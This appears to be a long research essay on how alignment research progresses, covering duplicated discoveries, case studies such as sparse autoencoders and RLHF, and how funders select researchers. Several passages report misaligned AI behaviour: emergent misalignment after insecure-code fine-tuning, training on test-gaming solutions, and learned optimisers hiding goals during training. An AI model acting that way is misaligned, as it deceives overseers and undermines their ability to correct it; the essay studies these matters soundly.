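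The range is so wide partly because overlapping work (a lower λ) and harder problems (a higher β) have similar effects. If research effort grows by 4.3% a year and technology by only 1.3 to 1.4%, either λ = 1 and β = 3.1 or λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 can explain the gap, and both fit the long-run record. In studies that only count researchers, a fall in their ability would also look like a low λ or a high β. Ekerdt and Wu argue that economists have mistaken part of this fall for ideas becoming harder to find.

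Duplicate discoveries alone cannot explain a λ as low as 0.2. In the Poisson model of chance discovery, doubling the number of researchers would produce 94% more distinct discoveries at the 2.9% rate of multiple discovery that Clancy reports for protein structures, and 41% more at the 38% rate that Potter found for famous inventions. The lower estimates of λ must also include other losses, such as newcomers taking less promising problems or waiting for the same equipment.

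The loss from duplicated work is probably small in neglected parts of alignment and larger where many groups pursue the same popular idea. AI agents also duplicate work. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents that shared notes made nearly the same change to a program two minutes apart. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached better results sooner, but at about three times the cost.

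The earlier results depend heavily on λ. If N researchers amount to only N^λ separate attempts, the expected best result grows as N^(λ/α). With α = 2, doubling the field raises the expected best result by 41% if λ is 1, by 30% if λ is 0.75, and by 7% if λ is 0.2. In the example with 10 years of serial time, the expected wait with ten groups is 12 years if λ is 1, 13.6 years if it is 0.75, and 22.6 years if it is 0.2. The economists' estimates describe whole countries and industries, so these figures show how sensitive the model is to λ and are not forecasts for alignment.

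### Best results, totals and weakest parts

The best-of-N calculation applies only to best-result problems, where one success makes the other attempts unnecessary. In a total problem, everyone's contribution adds to the result, as when volunteers map a coastline. In a weakest-part problem, the result is only as good as its worst component. The table shows how a field of 600 people would fare in each case if abilities follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, people join at random and nobody duplicates work.

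| Kind of problem | The field doubles | The best researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | Expected best rises by 41% | Expected best falls by 50% |
| Total | Total rises by 100% | Total falls by 4% |
| Weakest part | Improves only if newcomers strengthen the weakest part | Worsens only if the weakest part suffers |

In much conceptual alignment research, progress depends on the best result anyone produces. If somebody finds the right mathematical description of an AI that accepts correction, other researchers can adopt it and abandon their own attempts. The same is largely true of new training methods and interpretability techniques, although several imperfect ones may be useful together.

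Progress in testing models depends more on the total work done than on the best single result. A model might behave well in 1,000 situations and badly in the next one, so each additional tester can cover situations that the others missed. Extra people also add to the total when they build datasets, repeat other groups' experiments or label a network's internal features. An exceptional researcher can still contribute by designing tests that everyone else can run, because progress in test design depends on the best design rather than the total work done.

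The protection of a deployed AI system often fails if any one component fails. Suppose there are ten components, such as the training data, the monitoring program and the security of the model's files, and each has an independent 90% chance of holding. The whole system then has a 35% chance of holding. A brilliant specialist who makes one component nearly perfect raises this only to 39%, while ordinary improvements that bring all ten to 95% raise it to 60%.

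The reverse is true if harm occurs only when all the safeguards fail, because a single excellent safeguard may then be enough. But several developers are building very capable AI, and if any one of them could cause a catastrophe, the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is. A better alignment method would then not help until that developer also used it.

A line of research can change from one kind of problem to another as it develops. In interpretability, finding a good way to extract a model's internal features is a best-result problem, which one inventive person may solve. Examining millions of those features is a total problem, which more staff or better software will speed up. If a company then uses the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, it faces a weakest-part problem, because missing a single dangerous feature could make the decision wrong.

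## Who produced alignment's main ideas, and whether others were close

If alignment's main ideas came from irreplaceable people, other groups should rarely have been close to the same results. Seven well-known results, five experimental and two conceptual, allow a rough check of this.

### Reading and steering a model's activations

When a language model processes text, its artificial neurons produce numbers called activations. These numbers are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

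A sparse autoencoder is a simple second network trained to separate these features. It represents each set of activations as a combination of features from a large collection, and training penalises it for using many at once. Each resulting feature often corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as an apostrophe.

Two groups published this method for language models within a few weeks of each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, appeared in September 2023, and a paper by Bricken's group at Anthropic followed on 4 October. The Anthropic paper had 24 authors and used 8 billion sets of activations. Cunningham's group had five authors, used at most 50 million sets, and could finish a training run in under an hour on one graphics processor. Both groups found that the features were easier to interpret than neurons,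 so the basic result did not require a large company's resources.

The two groups were not fully independent. Both were responding to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper that suggested this family of methods as one of three ways to deal with superposition. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at the company Conjecture took up the suggestion within months. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they built artificial data from known features and found, to their slight surprise, that a sparse autoencoder recovered those features. They thanked Trenton Bricken for comments, and *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions that he later replicated the experiment at Anthropic. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge continued the work in early 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*, and Sharkey then joined Cunningham's group as a co-author.

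Bricken and colleagues describe the other group's work as independent and parallel. They also credit Sharkey's group with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches. If either group had stopped in mid-2023, the field would probably have had the method at most a few weeks later.

It is harder to say what would have happened if nobody had written *Toy Models of Superposition*. The tools predated it. According to the short history in *Position* (2025), a paper about uses of sparse autoencoders, researchers were training them on images by 2011. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied a closely related technique to a language model. A delay of a year or two therefore seems quite possible, but one of decades seems unlikely. As with Einstein and Hilbert, several people could finish the work once somebody had set up the problem.

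A result also isn't important just because two groups reached it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders are broadly similar whether the model is trained or has random weights, so high scores can't show that a sparse autoencoder has found what a model learned.

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, a technique called steering. In August 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a simple method for this in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then multiply the difference by a chosen number and add it to the model's activations on a new prompt.

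In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues steered a model towards more truthful answers. In October, Eric Todd and colleagues found vectors that made a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its activations. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) treats both results, along with that of Turner's group, as examples of one technique. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, and Turner's group cites them. Some of these groups may have read one another's early reports, so the dates do not prove that they worked independently. But at least four groups worked on the technique within two years, so the field probably did not need any particular one of them.

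### Unexpected effects of fine-tuning

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it would write computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own learned behaviour.

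Other people had come close. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. Their models complied with harmful requests more often, whereas Betley's gave malicious answers that nobody had asked for. Earlier in February 2025, Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues reported a narrower version of Betley's effect, in which models fine-tuned to deceive users about certain topics also produced more hate speech and stereotypes. Because companies and academics fine-tune models constantly, somebody else would probably have noticed the broader effect before long, though perhaps without recognising that it needed explaining.

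Betley's group also found that the model did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Eight months later, two groups published a general remedy based on the same principle, called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less.

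In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English but often kept the capitals. A single sentence telling the model it was a malicious, evil assistant also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

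In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the same idea against cheating. They trained a small model on programming solutions that all passed the visible test but did not solve the general problem. With two of their four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. But the method could be fragile. In another experiment, on a model's tendency to agree with users, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in one instruction made the method much less effective.

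Wichers and colleagues write that they learned the other group was testing the same idea, and that Daniel Tan then suggested the name. This is the clearest multiple discovery of the seven. A third October paper, by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, applied a similar method to reinforcement learning, but it shares three authors with Wichers's paper, so it does not count as a third independent discovery.

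The groups worked at different institutions but belonged to the same research community. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, a senior author on the other paper, for feedback. Two of them, Tan and Niels Warncke, had also helped discover emergent misalignment. If either group had not done its work, the other would still have introduced inoculation prompting at about the same time. But both groups would have lacked one of their main clues without Betley's experiments.

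### Learning from human preferences

The most widely used of the seven results is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In June 2017 Paul Christiano and five colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the researchers then trained the program to behave in ways the network predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

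Researchers had been training programs from comparisons since at least 2011. Christiano and his co-authors wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had used it on much smaller problems. Christiano's group advanced the approach by making it work with deep neural networks on video games and simulated robots.

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley presented a related method at a conference in July 2017. They learned what people wanted from a simulated car by asking them to compare pairs of drives, but they described each drive with a few hand-picked measurements. Researchers submit conference papers months in advance, so Sadigh's group must have done most of this work before Christiano's paper appeared.

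Something similar happened when the method was applied to language. In September 2019 OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to fine-tune a language model. That same month Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly in Darmstadt, published a program that learned to summarise news articles from human ratings. They worked in language processing and had no particular connection to alignment. So people in two neighbouring fields were already close to the idea. It is less clear that anyone else would have kept working on it for the five years between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT, and this persistence may have been harder to replace than the idea.

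### Two conceptual results

In September 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. One co-author was Nate Soares, who later argued that alignment researchers' efforts do not add together. The method treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. One reader trained in logic had expected a standard self-reference argument to rule out any such method.

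The result built on older ideas. Bruno de Finetti connected probability with fair bets in the 1930s, and in 2001 Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games. MIRI and its associates, including Christiano, had worked on probabilities for mathematical statements for several years. But no other group is known to have published an equivalent result, and a reader who had studied the earlier work judged that nobody else was close.

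Logical induction is therefore the best candidate for a singleton among the seven. But very few people were looking for it, so the lack of a second discoverer may reflect how small the field was as much as how unusual Garrabrant is. Since 2016, nobody has had a reason to discover it again. Without it, alignment theory would have had a gap, but companies would probably train their models in much the same way, because the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

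The other conceptual result concerns learned optimisers. Training searches through many possible networks for one that performs well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues pointed out that the network it finds might itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal could differ from the one the developers trained it for. Such a network might behave well during training to prevent its goal from being changed. The paper gave alignment much of its later vocabulary, including "inner alignment", the problem of making the network's goal match the training goal.

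Parts of this argument were older. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had discussed "optimisation daemons", unwanted optimisers that arise inside a larger search. They often compared these daemons with humans, whom evolution selected for having descendants but who want many other things. In March 2019, about three months before Hubinger's paper, Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* argued that training might produce systems that seek influence because doing so helps them score well. Christiano belonged to the same small circle, so his essay was not clearly independent.

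Nobody else is known to have worked out the full analysis at that time, but people were already discussing the underlying worry, and one of them would probably have developed it further within a few years. Without Hubinger and his co-authors, the field might have gone longer without a clear statement of the problem that outsiders could read and test.

### Why experiments may be duplicated more often

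The number of multiple discoveries depends on how closely two results must match to count as the same. For each idea, the table gives the closest known result from another group.

| Result | Kind | Closest result by another group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Experimental | Same method | A few weeks |
| Steering | Experimental | Same basic method, different aim | About two months |
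| Inoculation prompting | Experimental | Same method | Same month |
| Learning from human preferences | Experimental | Similar method on a simpler problem | About one month |
| Emergent misalignment | Experimental | Narrower effect | Same month |
| Learned optimisers | Conceptual | Part of the argument | About three months |
| Logical induction | Conceptual | None known | None known |

Three of the seven results are multiples if only a close match counts, and six are if a partial match is enough. All three results with close matches are experimental, but this is weak evidence that experiments and concepts differ. If the three close matches had fallen at random among the seven results, there would have been a 29% chance that neither conceptual result had one.

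Still, there are good reasons to expect a difference between experimental and conceptual work. Experimenters share tools, so many of them can take the same next step at the same time. Anyone with a graphics processor could train a small sparse autoencoder on a public model, and Tan's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through a service that OpenAI sells. Conceptual researchers have no equivalent service for turning a half-formed idea into a result.

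Experimental work also has many more people. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, of which 657 were on interpretability and only 27 on agent foundations. Suppose 38% of interpretability discoveries were multiples, the share Potter found for famous inventions. Under the Poisson model of chance discovery, researchers would then make each possible discovery 0.9 times on average. With one twenty-fourth as many attempts, the average would be 0.0375, and only 2% of discoveries would be multiples. Multiples could therefore be much rarer in conceptual work even if its problems were no harder. The true ratio of attempts is probably smaller, because agent foundations researchers publish much of their work outside conferences.

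Conceptual duplicates are also harder to recognise. Two sparse autoencoders have nearly the same equations, so a reader can match them at a glance. But experts could reasonably disagree about whether "optimisation daemons", "influence-seeking" systems and learned optimisers are one idea or three. If historians miss more conceptual duplicates than experimental ones, conceptual work will look more dependent on individuals than it is.

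Both conceptual results date from before 2020, when the field was far smaller, while four of the five experimental ones date from 2023 or later. Some people conclude that the field's growth has brought little conceptual progress. The dates also mean that the kind of work and the size of the field changed together, and seven cases are too few to separate their effects on duplication.

In several of these cases, however, the duplicated work responded to something already published. *Toy Models of Superposition* prompted the work on sparse autoencoders, and both inoculation groups got a clue from Betley's experiments. A large field seems good at quickly developing an idea once somebody has pointed it out. The cases provide less evidence about how many people could have pointed it out first.

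### How concentrated the field's work is

The same people appear repeatedly in these histories. Garrabrant co-wrote both conceptual papers. Turner worked on steering and on the October 2025 paper about reinforcement learning. Tan and Warncke worked on both emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. Christiano led the work on human preferences, contributed to the research behind logical induction, and wrote the essay closest to the analysis of learned optimisers.

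This pattern resembles Merton's view that one great scientist is equivalent to many lesser ones. In a small field, though, we would expect the same names to recur even if all the researchers were equally able. Selecting famous results makes this repetition more likely.

Larger samples show that most authors write only one paper. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 78% had only one paper, or 73% excluding those who worked only on ethics. Lotka's inverse-square law predicts 61%. Many of the one-paper authors had only recently entered a fast-growing field, so their share should fall as some publish again.

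Roytburg and Miller also studied how co-authorship connects safety researchers to ethics researchers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between people in the two groups. The best-connected 1%, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals.

Their comparisons weaken this conclusion. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors, the top 1% were still on 53% of the chains. When they rewired the network at random but kept each person's number of connections, the figure was 38%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from some people having many co-authors, which is normal in science. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same in both comparison networks.

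*What holds AI safety together* examines a smaller set of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, which social scientists chose by hand to represent the field's canon. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and more than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. People who listed different affiliations on different papers made up under 10% of all authors, but over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often linked others together. This is partly because they published more, since an author needs at least two papers to list different affiliations, and more papers also bring more co-authors.

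Readers objected that the sample leaves out a great deal. One pointed out that the training programme MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar organisations would bring the total to 400 or 500. A canon also favours well-known people by design, so it cannot show how much of the field's work they do.

Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences come from many organisations. The three that led the most were MATS with 48, the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42, together about 6% of the total. Companies contribute more than these counts show, because their researchers often help with papers that others lead. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers. Funding is much more concentrated. Authors thanked the foundation Open Philanthropy in 120 papers and the next most common philanthropic funder in only 10.

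Citations are somewhat more concentrated than papers, at least by country. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 30% of AI safety articles had an author at an American organisation, compared with 44% of the most-cited 10%. No comparable figures exist for individual alignment researchers, so nobody has shown whether their citations are more concentrated than those of physicists or computer scientists.

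### A study that would give a rate

Seven hand-picked results cannot show how often alignment researchers duplicate one another's discoveries. Famous results attract more rivals than ordinary ones, and people remember a coincidence better than its absence. Even if the seven were a random sample, finding three duplicated discoveries among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 10% to 82%.

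A proper study of duplication would start from a list of work that nobody had chosen for being duplicated, such as every safety paper at the main conferences and every technical post on the field's research forums over several years. Researchers would draw experimental and conceptual results from it at random. For each result, they would state the main claim in plain language and search for the same claim in work from the two years before and after. Experts who did not know the authors or dates would then judge whether each pair matched, and the study would report how often they disagreed.

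The researchers would also interview the authors and ask for dated drafts, code and messages. These could show whether two groups worked independently, as the acknowledgments did for inoculation prompting. The interviews should include people who abandoned a project because someone else published first, since their work never appears in the literature. Counting the people working on each problem would help separate the effect of conceptual difficulty from that of having few researchers.

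Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 10% of experimental results and 2% of conceptual results were multiples, researchers would need about 140 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main conferences have accepted only 27 papers on agent foundations since 2019, so most of the conceptual sample would have to come from the forums.

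## Whether exceptional researchers can be found in advance

A funder who wants more researchers like Christiano and Garrabrant has to identify them before they have done anything important. How well the search works depends on how rare they are and how often the selection test is wrong.

### Why most people who pass a good test are not exceptional

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a fellowship and 100 of them are exceptional. A test that passes 80% of the exceptional applicants and 10% of the rest would pass 80 exceptional people and 990 others. If a funder hired everyone who passed, about 7% of them would be exceptional, compared with 1% if it chose at random. The test helps a great deal, but most of the people hired would still not be exceptional.

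A second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently would pass 64 of the remaining 80 exceptional people and 99 of the other 990, raising the share who are exceptional to 39%. The table continues the calculation and adds a case where only 1 applicant in 1,000 is exceptional.

| Tests passed | Share exceptional, if 1 in 100 applicants is | Share exceptional, if 1 in 1,000 applicants is | Exceptional applicants lost |
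|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| One | 7% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Two | 39% | 6% | 36% |
| Three | 84% | 34% | 49% |

If everyone who passes gets a year's salary of $150,000, the funder in the first case spends $2 million per exceptional person after one test and about $380,000 after two. But each extra test also rejects some exceptional people, and three tests together reject nearly half of them.

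How much a second test helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If it mostly measures the same thing, it might pass 76 of the 80 exceptional people who passed the first test, but also 495 of the 990 others. The share of exceptional people among those who pass would then rise only from 7% to 13%.

### Mathematical olympiads

The best evidence that a test can pick out future researchers comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

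About 22% of the International Mathematical Olympiad participants studied earned a doctorate in mathematics, and 0.2% won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. Each additional point scored at the Olympiad was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate and 4.3% more citations, and points on the hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the easy ones. Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments.

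The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians aged about 40 or under, which favours people who start early. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) therefore covers 126 major prizes in science, mathematics and engineering. One in 56 IMO gold medallists wins such a prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 undergraduates at Caltech, which had the highest rate among ten leading universities.

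An IMO gold medal is an unusually strong signal for a test of this kind, but only one in 56 gold medalists wins a major prize. Former IMO contestants won about 13% of the mathematics prizes awarded from 2010 to 2023, so a funder who recruited only from the IMO would have missed most of the winners. Some of those winners, however, grew up before the contest had spread to most countries.

Contests in other subjects were much weaker predictors of later prizes. Agarwal and colleagues found one prizewinner among former contestants in the chemistry olympiad and none from biology. Former IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than former contestants in the informatics olympiad (10) or the physics olympiad (9) won in any field. Mathematical ability therefore seems to carry over somewhat to other sciences, but nearly nine in ten of the IMO contestants' prizes were in mathematics.

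A medal could also help a career directly by getting the winner into a better university. This effect seems small, since people who narrowly won a higher medal were no more likely to pursue a doctorate than those who narrowly missed it.

Agarwal and Gaule also found that much of this talent goes unused. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They were also about half as likely to get a doctorate from a top department. If contestants from all poorer countries had produced as much as those from rich ones, total citations for all contestants would have been about 17% higher. Some of the gap might come from contestants who trained harder for the same score, or who entered mainly to get into a university and never wanted to be mathematicians.

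Many more able people never reach the contest. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but produced 64% of the gold medallists. Funders who look beyond the usual countries and universities may therefore find able people whom nobody else is trying to hire, but they will have fewer credentials to judge them by.

### Gifted children and late developers

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several groups of American children since the 1970s who took the SAT, a university entrance exam, at about age 12 or 13. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top?* (2014) describes the most selective group, 320 children whose scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% had a doctorate of some kind, compared with 2% of the population, and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university.

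*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* compared 380 people who had earned similarly rare scores as children to 586 who had been graduate students at top-ranked American programmes in mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences. By their mid-30s, the two groups were about equally successful. A test lasting a few hours at age 12 thus predicted success roughly as well as admissions committees did a decade later with full academic records.

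Higher scores continue to help even among very able children. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) compared the highest and lowest quarters of children in the top 1% and concluded that "more ability is better", though other things matter too. The gain is modest for some outcomes. In a larger group from the same study, 1,650 children in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university about four decades later. Among the top 1 in 10,000, a group a hundred times as selective, the figure was 7.5%, less than twice as high. The comparison is a little unfair to the more selective group, because its members were only 38 years old and still had time to get tenure.

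The scores also did not show which of these children would do the most. Seven of the 320 had received more than 77% of the group's research grants. So even a funder who picked only one child in 10,000 would have ended up with a group in which a few people did most of the grant-funded research.

Early tests also miss people who develop late. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on about 35,000 top performers in science, music, chess and sport. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of those who competed internationally as adults had not done so as juniors. In chess, the best young players and the best adult players were nearly 90% different people.

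However, the odds of reaching international championships as adults were 49 times higher for junior internationals than for other young athletes. Both findings can be true because fewer than 1% of young athletes compete internationally, so even with much better odds they can be a minority of the athletes who reach that level as adults.

Güllich and colleagues go further and argue that, among top performers, the best adults had been worse than their rivals when young. The early work of Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry was cited less than that of nominees who never won. German laureates took longer to get their first professorship than winners of the country's highest national science award, and laureates had more experience in other disciplines.

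Critics think this pattern comes from studying only successful people. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population and that the correlation reverses only because the sample consists of elites. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reproduces such reversals in simulations and in data from chess and athletics.

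For example, suppose scientists get a Nobel nomination when the points for their early and late work add up to at least 12. Someone with 10 points for early work needs only 2 more, while someone with 3 needs 9. Among nominees, people with weaker early work will have stronger late work on average, even if early and late work are unrelated among scientists in general.

This objection matters for recruiters because they choose among applicants, not Nobel nominees. For them, early success is a good sign, but a slow start is a poor reason to reject someone who already meets a high standard. One participant in the debate over Soares's argument worried about this kind of person, who learns new mathematics slowly but eventually uses it better than quick learners do.

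### Whether reviewers can rank the best proposals

Funders usually judge researchers by their record and a research proposal. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with results for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, after accounting for the applicant's past publications and grants. Reviewers evidently found useful information in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

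The following year, the microbiologist Ferric Fang and two colleagues reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the best 20%. Within that group, the scores poorly predicted how productive a grant would be. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell good proposals from weak ones but not to predict which of the good ones will be exceptional. Predicting that matters more to an alignment funder looking for rare individuals.

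Adding reviewers does not necessarily solve this. In a later experiment, 43 reviewers scored the same 25 applications, and two scores for one application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. Averaging many such scores would remove some of the noise, but only if the reviewers shared some idea of quality.

### Why MATS's interviewees trusted conversation

In early 2024 MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about the people the field needed. The resulting report, by yams, Jones and colleagues, sorts them into three types, though it notes that few people fit only one:

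- **Connectors** originate research directions by linking theory with experiments. The examples include Christiano, Hubinger and Turner, who led three of the seven well-known alignment results described earlier.
- **Iterators** run experiments fast and use each result to choose the next one. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda are examples.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research well enough to help with it, but are most useful as managers and communicators.

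Iterators are fairly easy to recognise. If two researchers have spent equally long in academia, the one who has written many more papers of the same quality is probably the better Iterator. A programming test also helps, since the faster of two people with the same score is likely to be stronger.

Connectors have no such record at the start. They often need a long time to absorb other people's theories before they produce anything useful, and until then they can look much like people who will never have a good idea. Many of their theories concern superintelligent AI, so experiments cannot yet show which are right. One interviewee complained that there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Others in the field often recognise a Connector's potential only once that person is contributing or talking with them regularly.

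The most common view among interviewees was that finding Connectors required several experts to talk with each person at length, usually over weeks. A few thought a measure of general intelligence or a programming test would be enough. Long conversations make sense because Connectors have to choose their own problems, and tests use problems that are already set. Over several weeks, an expert can raise an objection and see whether the person comes back with a better idea, a better defence or the same argument.

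The report gives no figures on how often such judgments are right, and these would be hard to collect. Even if everyone agreed on five exceptional alignment researchers and the experts had recognised four of them early, the experts' true success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Checking the people experts turned down would be harder still, since many of them will have left the field.

Experts may also prefer people who think as they do. Yams and colleagues note that even a respected Connector may not suit an organisation whose leaders do not share that person's ideas. Some interviewees found that people with vision and research taste (skill at choosing worthwhile questions) were less willing to compromise. That could be a real trade-off, or it could result from selection, like the pattern among Nobel nominees, if organisations hire people who are either visionary or easy to work with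 and rarely see those who are neither.

Few organisations wanted more Connectors, because most small ones exist to pursue the ideas of the Connector who founded them. A commenter objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A would-be Connector who cannot find a job may therefore still be capable. MATS decided to favour Iterators in selection, and to give Connectors time and contact with other researchers without judging them by their first results.

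Assessing applicants closely takes a lot of expert time. If three experts each spent ten hours with all 10,000 applicants in the earlier example, they would need 300,000 hours. If they talked only with the 163 who had passed two quick tests, they would need 4,890 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. But they would never meet the 36 exceptional people the tests had rejected. One interviewee recommended a version of this two-stage process to MATS, with an initial screen followed by an interview for everyone who passed.

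### How alignment has searched

Since 2012 a free summer camp called SPARC has taught mathematically gifted high-school students about reasoning, probability and related subjects. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on risks from AI, recommended a grant of $28,000 to give medallists at two mathematical olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky that had drawn many people into the field. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship offered $50,000 scholarships for up to 100 high-school students.

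The case for this kind of outreach is that the right people are easy to find. The IMO awards around 50 gold medals a year, and historically 1 in 56 gold medalists has gone on to win a major prize, so each year's group should include about one future winner. A funder can contact all 50 for very little money. The drawback is that a 17-year-old may need ten years to become an independent researcher, and very capable AI could arrive sooner.

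Christiano won a silver medal at the 2008 IMO, which fits the idea that olympiads attract people alignment needs. But able students who become interested in AI may build it instead of working on alignment. Agarwal and colleagues point out that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, had competed in olympiads.

MATS, a selective fellowship, began with five people whom the organisers chose from an introductory course on AI safety. At the time of the 2024 report, its main research phase lasted ten weeks and served to test fellows as well as train them. A mentor can see how a fellow chooses problems and reacts to failure, much as in the long conversations that the interviewees recommended. Yams and colleagues admit that the programme relies heavily on selecting people who already have most of the necessary skills, since ten weeks is too short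 to teach them.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that its alumni do well partly because leading researchers give them references. He said MATS chooses mentors with help from a committee of experts whom its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), consulted or would have consulted. This probably keeps out a lot of weak research. But if the same small group influences who becomes a mentor, who gets a reference and who receives a grant, these are not three independent signs of a person's ability, and someone whose approach the group undervalues could miss out on all three for that reason.

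A fellowship's acceptance rate shows how many people want to join, but it is weak evidence of how well the fellowship selects. Suppose a programme with 10,000 applicants filled 500 places at random from the 1,070 who passed the first test in the earlier example. It would accept 5% of applicants, but only about 37 of its 500 fellows would be exceptional.

In 2022, users of LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the field's conceptual work, discussed whether anyone had tried to persuade Terence Tao or other leading mathematicians to work on alignment. Tao would pass nearly any test a funder could design. He scored 760 on the mathematics SAT at age eight, won an IMO gold medal at 13 and received the Fields Medal at 31. Such a record removes most of the doubt about ability, and even a salary of several million dollars would be cheap if hiring him brought a key result forward by years.

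Yudkowsky rejected the idea that same month in his essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that funders cannot pay $5 million each to recognised geniuses from other fields and expect great alignment work. Mathematicians can find out fairly quickly whether a proof is correct, and someone who excels with that feedback may do much worse where nobody can tell good work from bad. He also thought newcomers would not know where the real difficulties were, and funders could not tell whether the newcomers had found them.

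The olympiad results partly support him, since former IMO contestants won some prizes outside mathematics but far fewer than in it. However, some conceptual alignment problems are mathematical. Garrabrant came to the field from a mathematics doctorate and led the work on logical induction, so mathematical skill does transfer to problems that somebody has already stated precisely. It is much less certain whether that skill also helps people find the right problem. A funder could pay several mathematicians to work on alignment for a few months and see what they produce. But a Connector may need longer to produce anything, so a disappointing result would not show that the person was wrong for the field.

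## Whether to concentrate money on a few researchers

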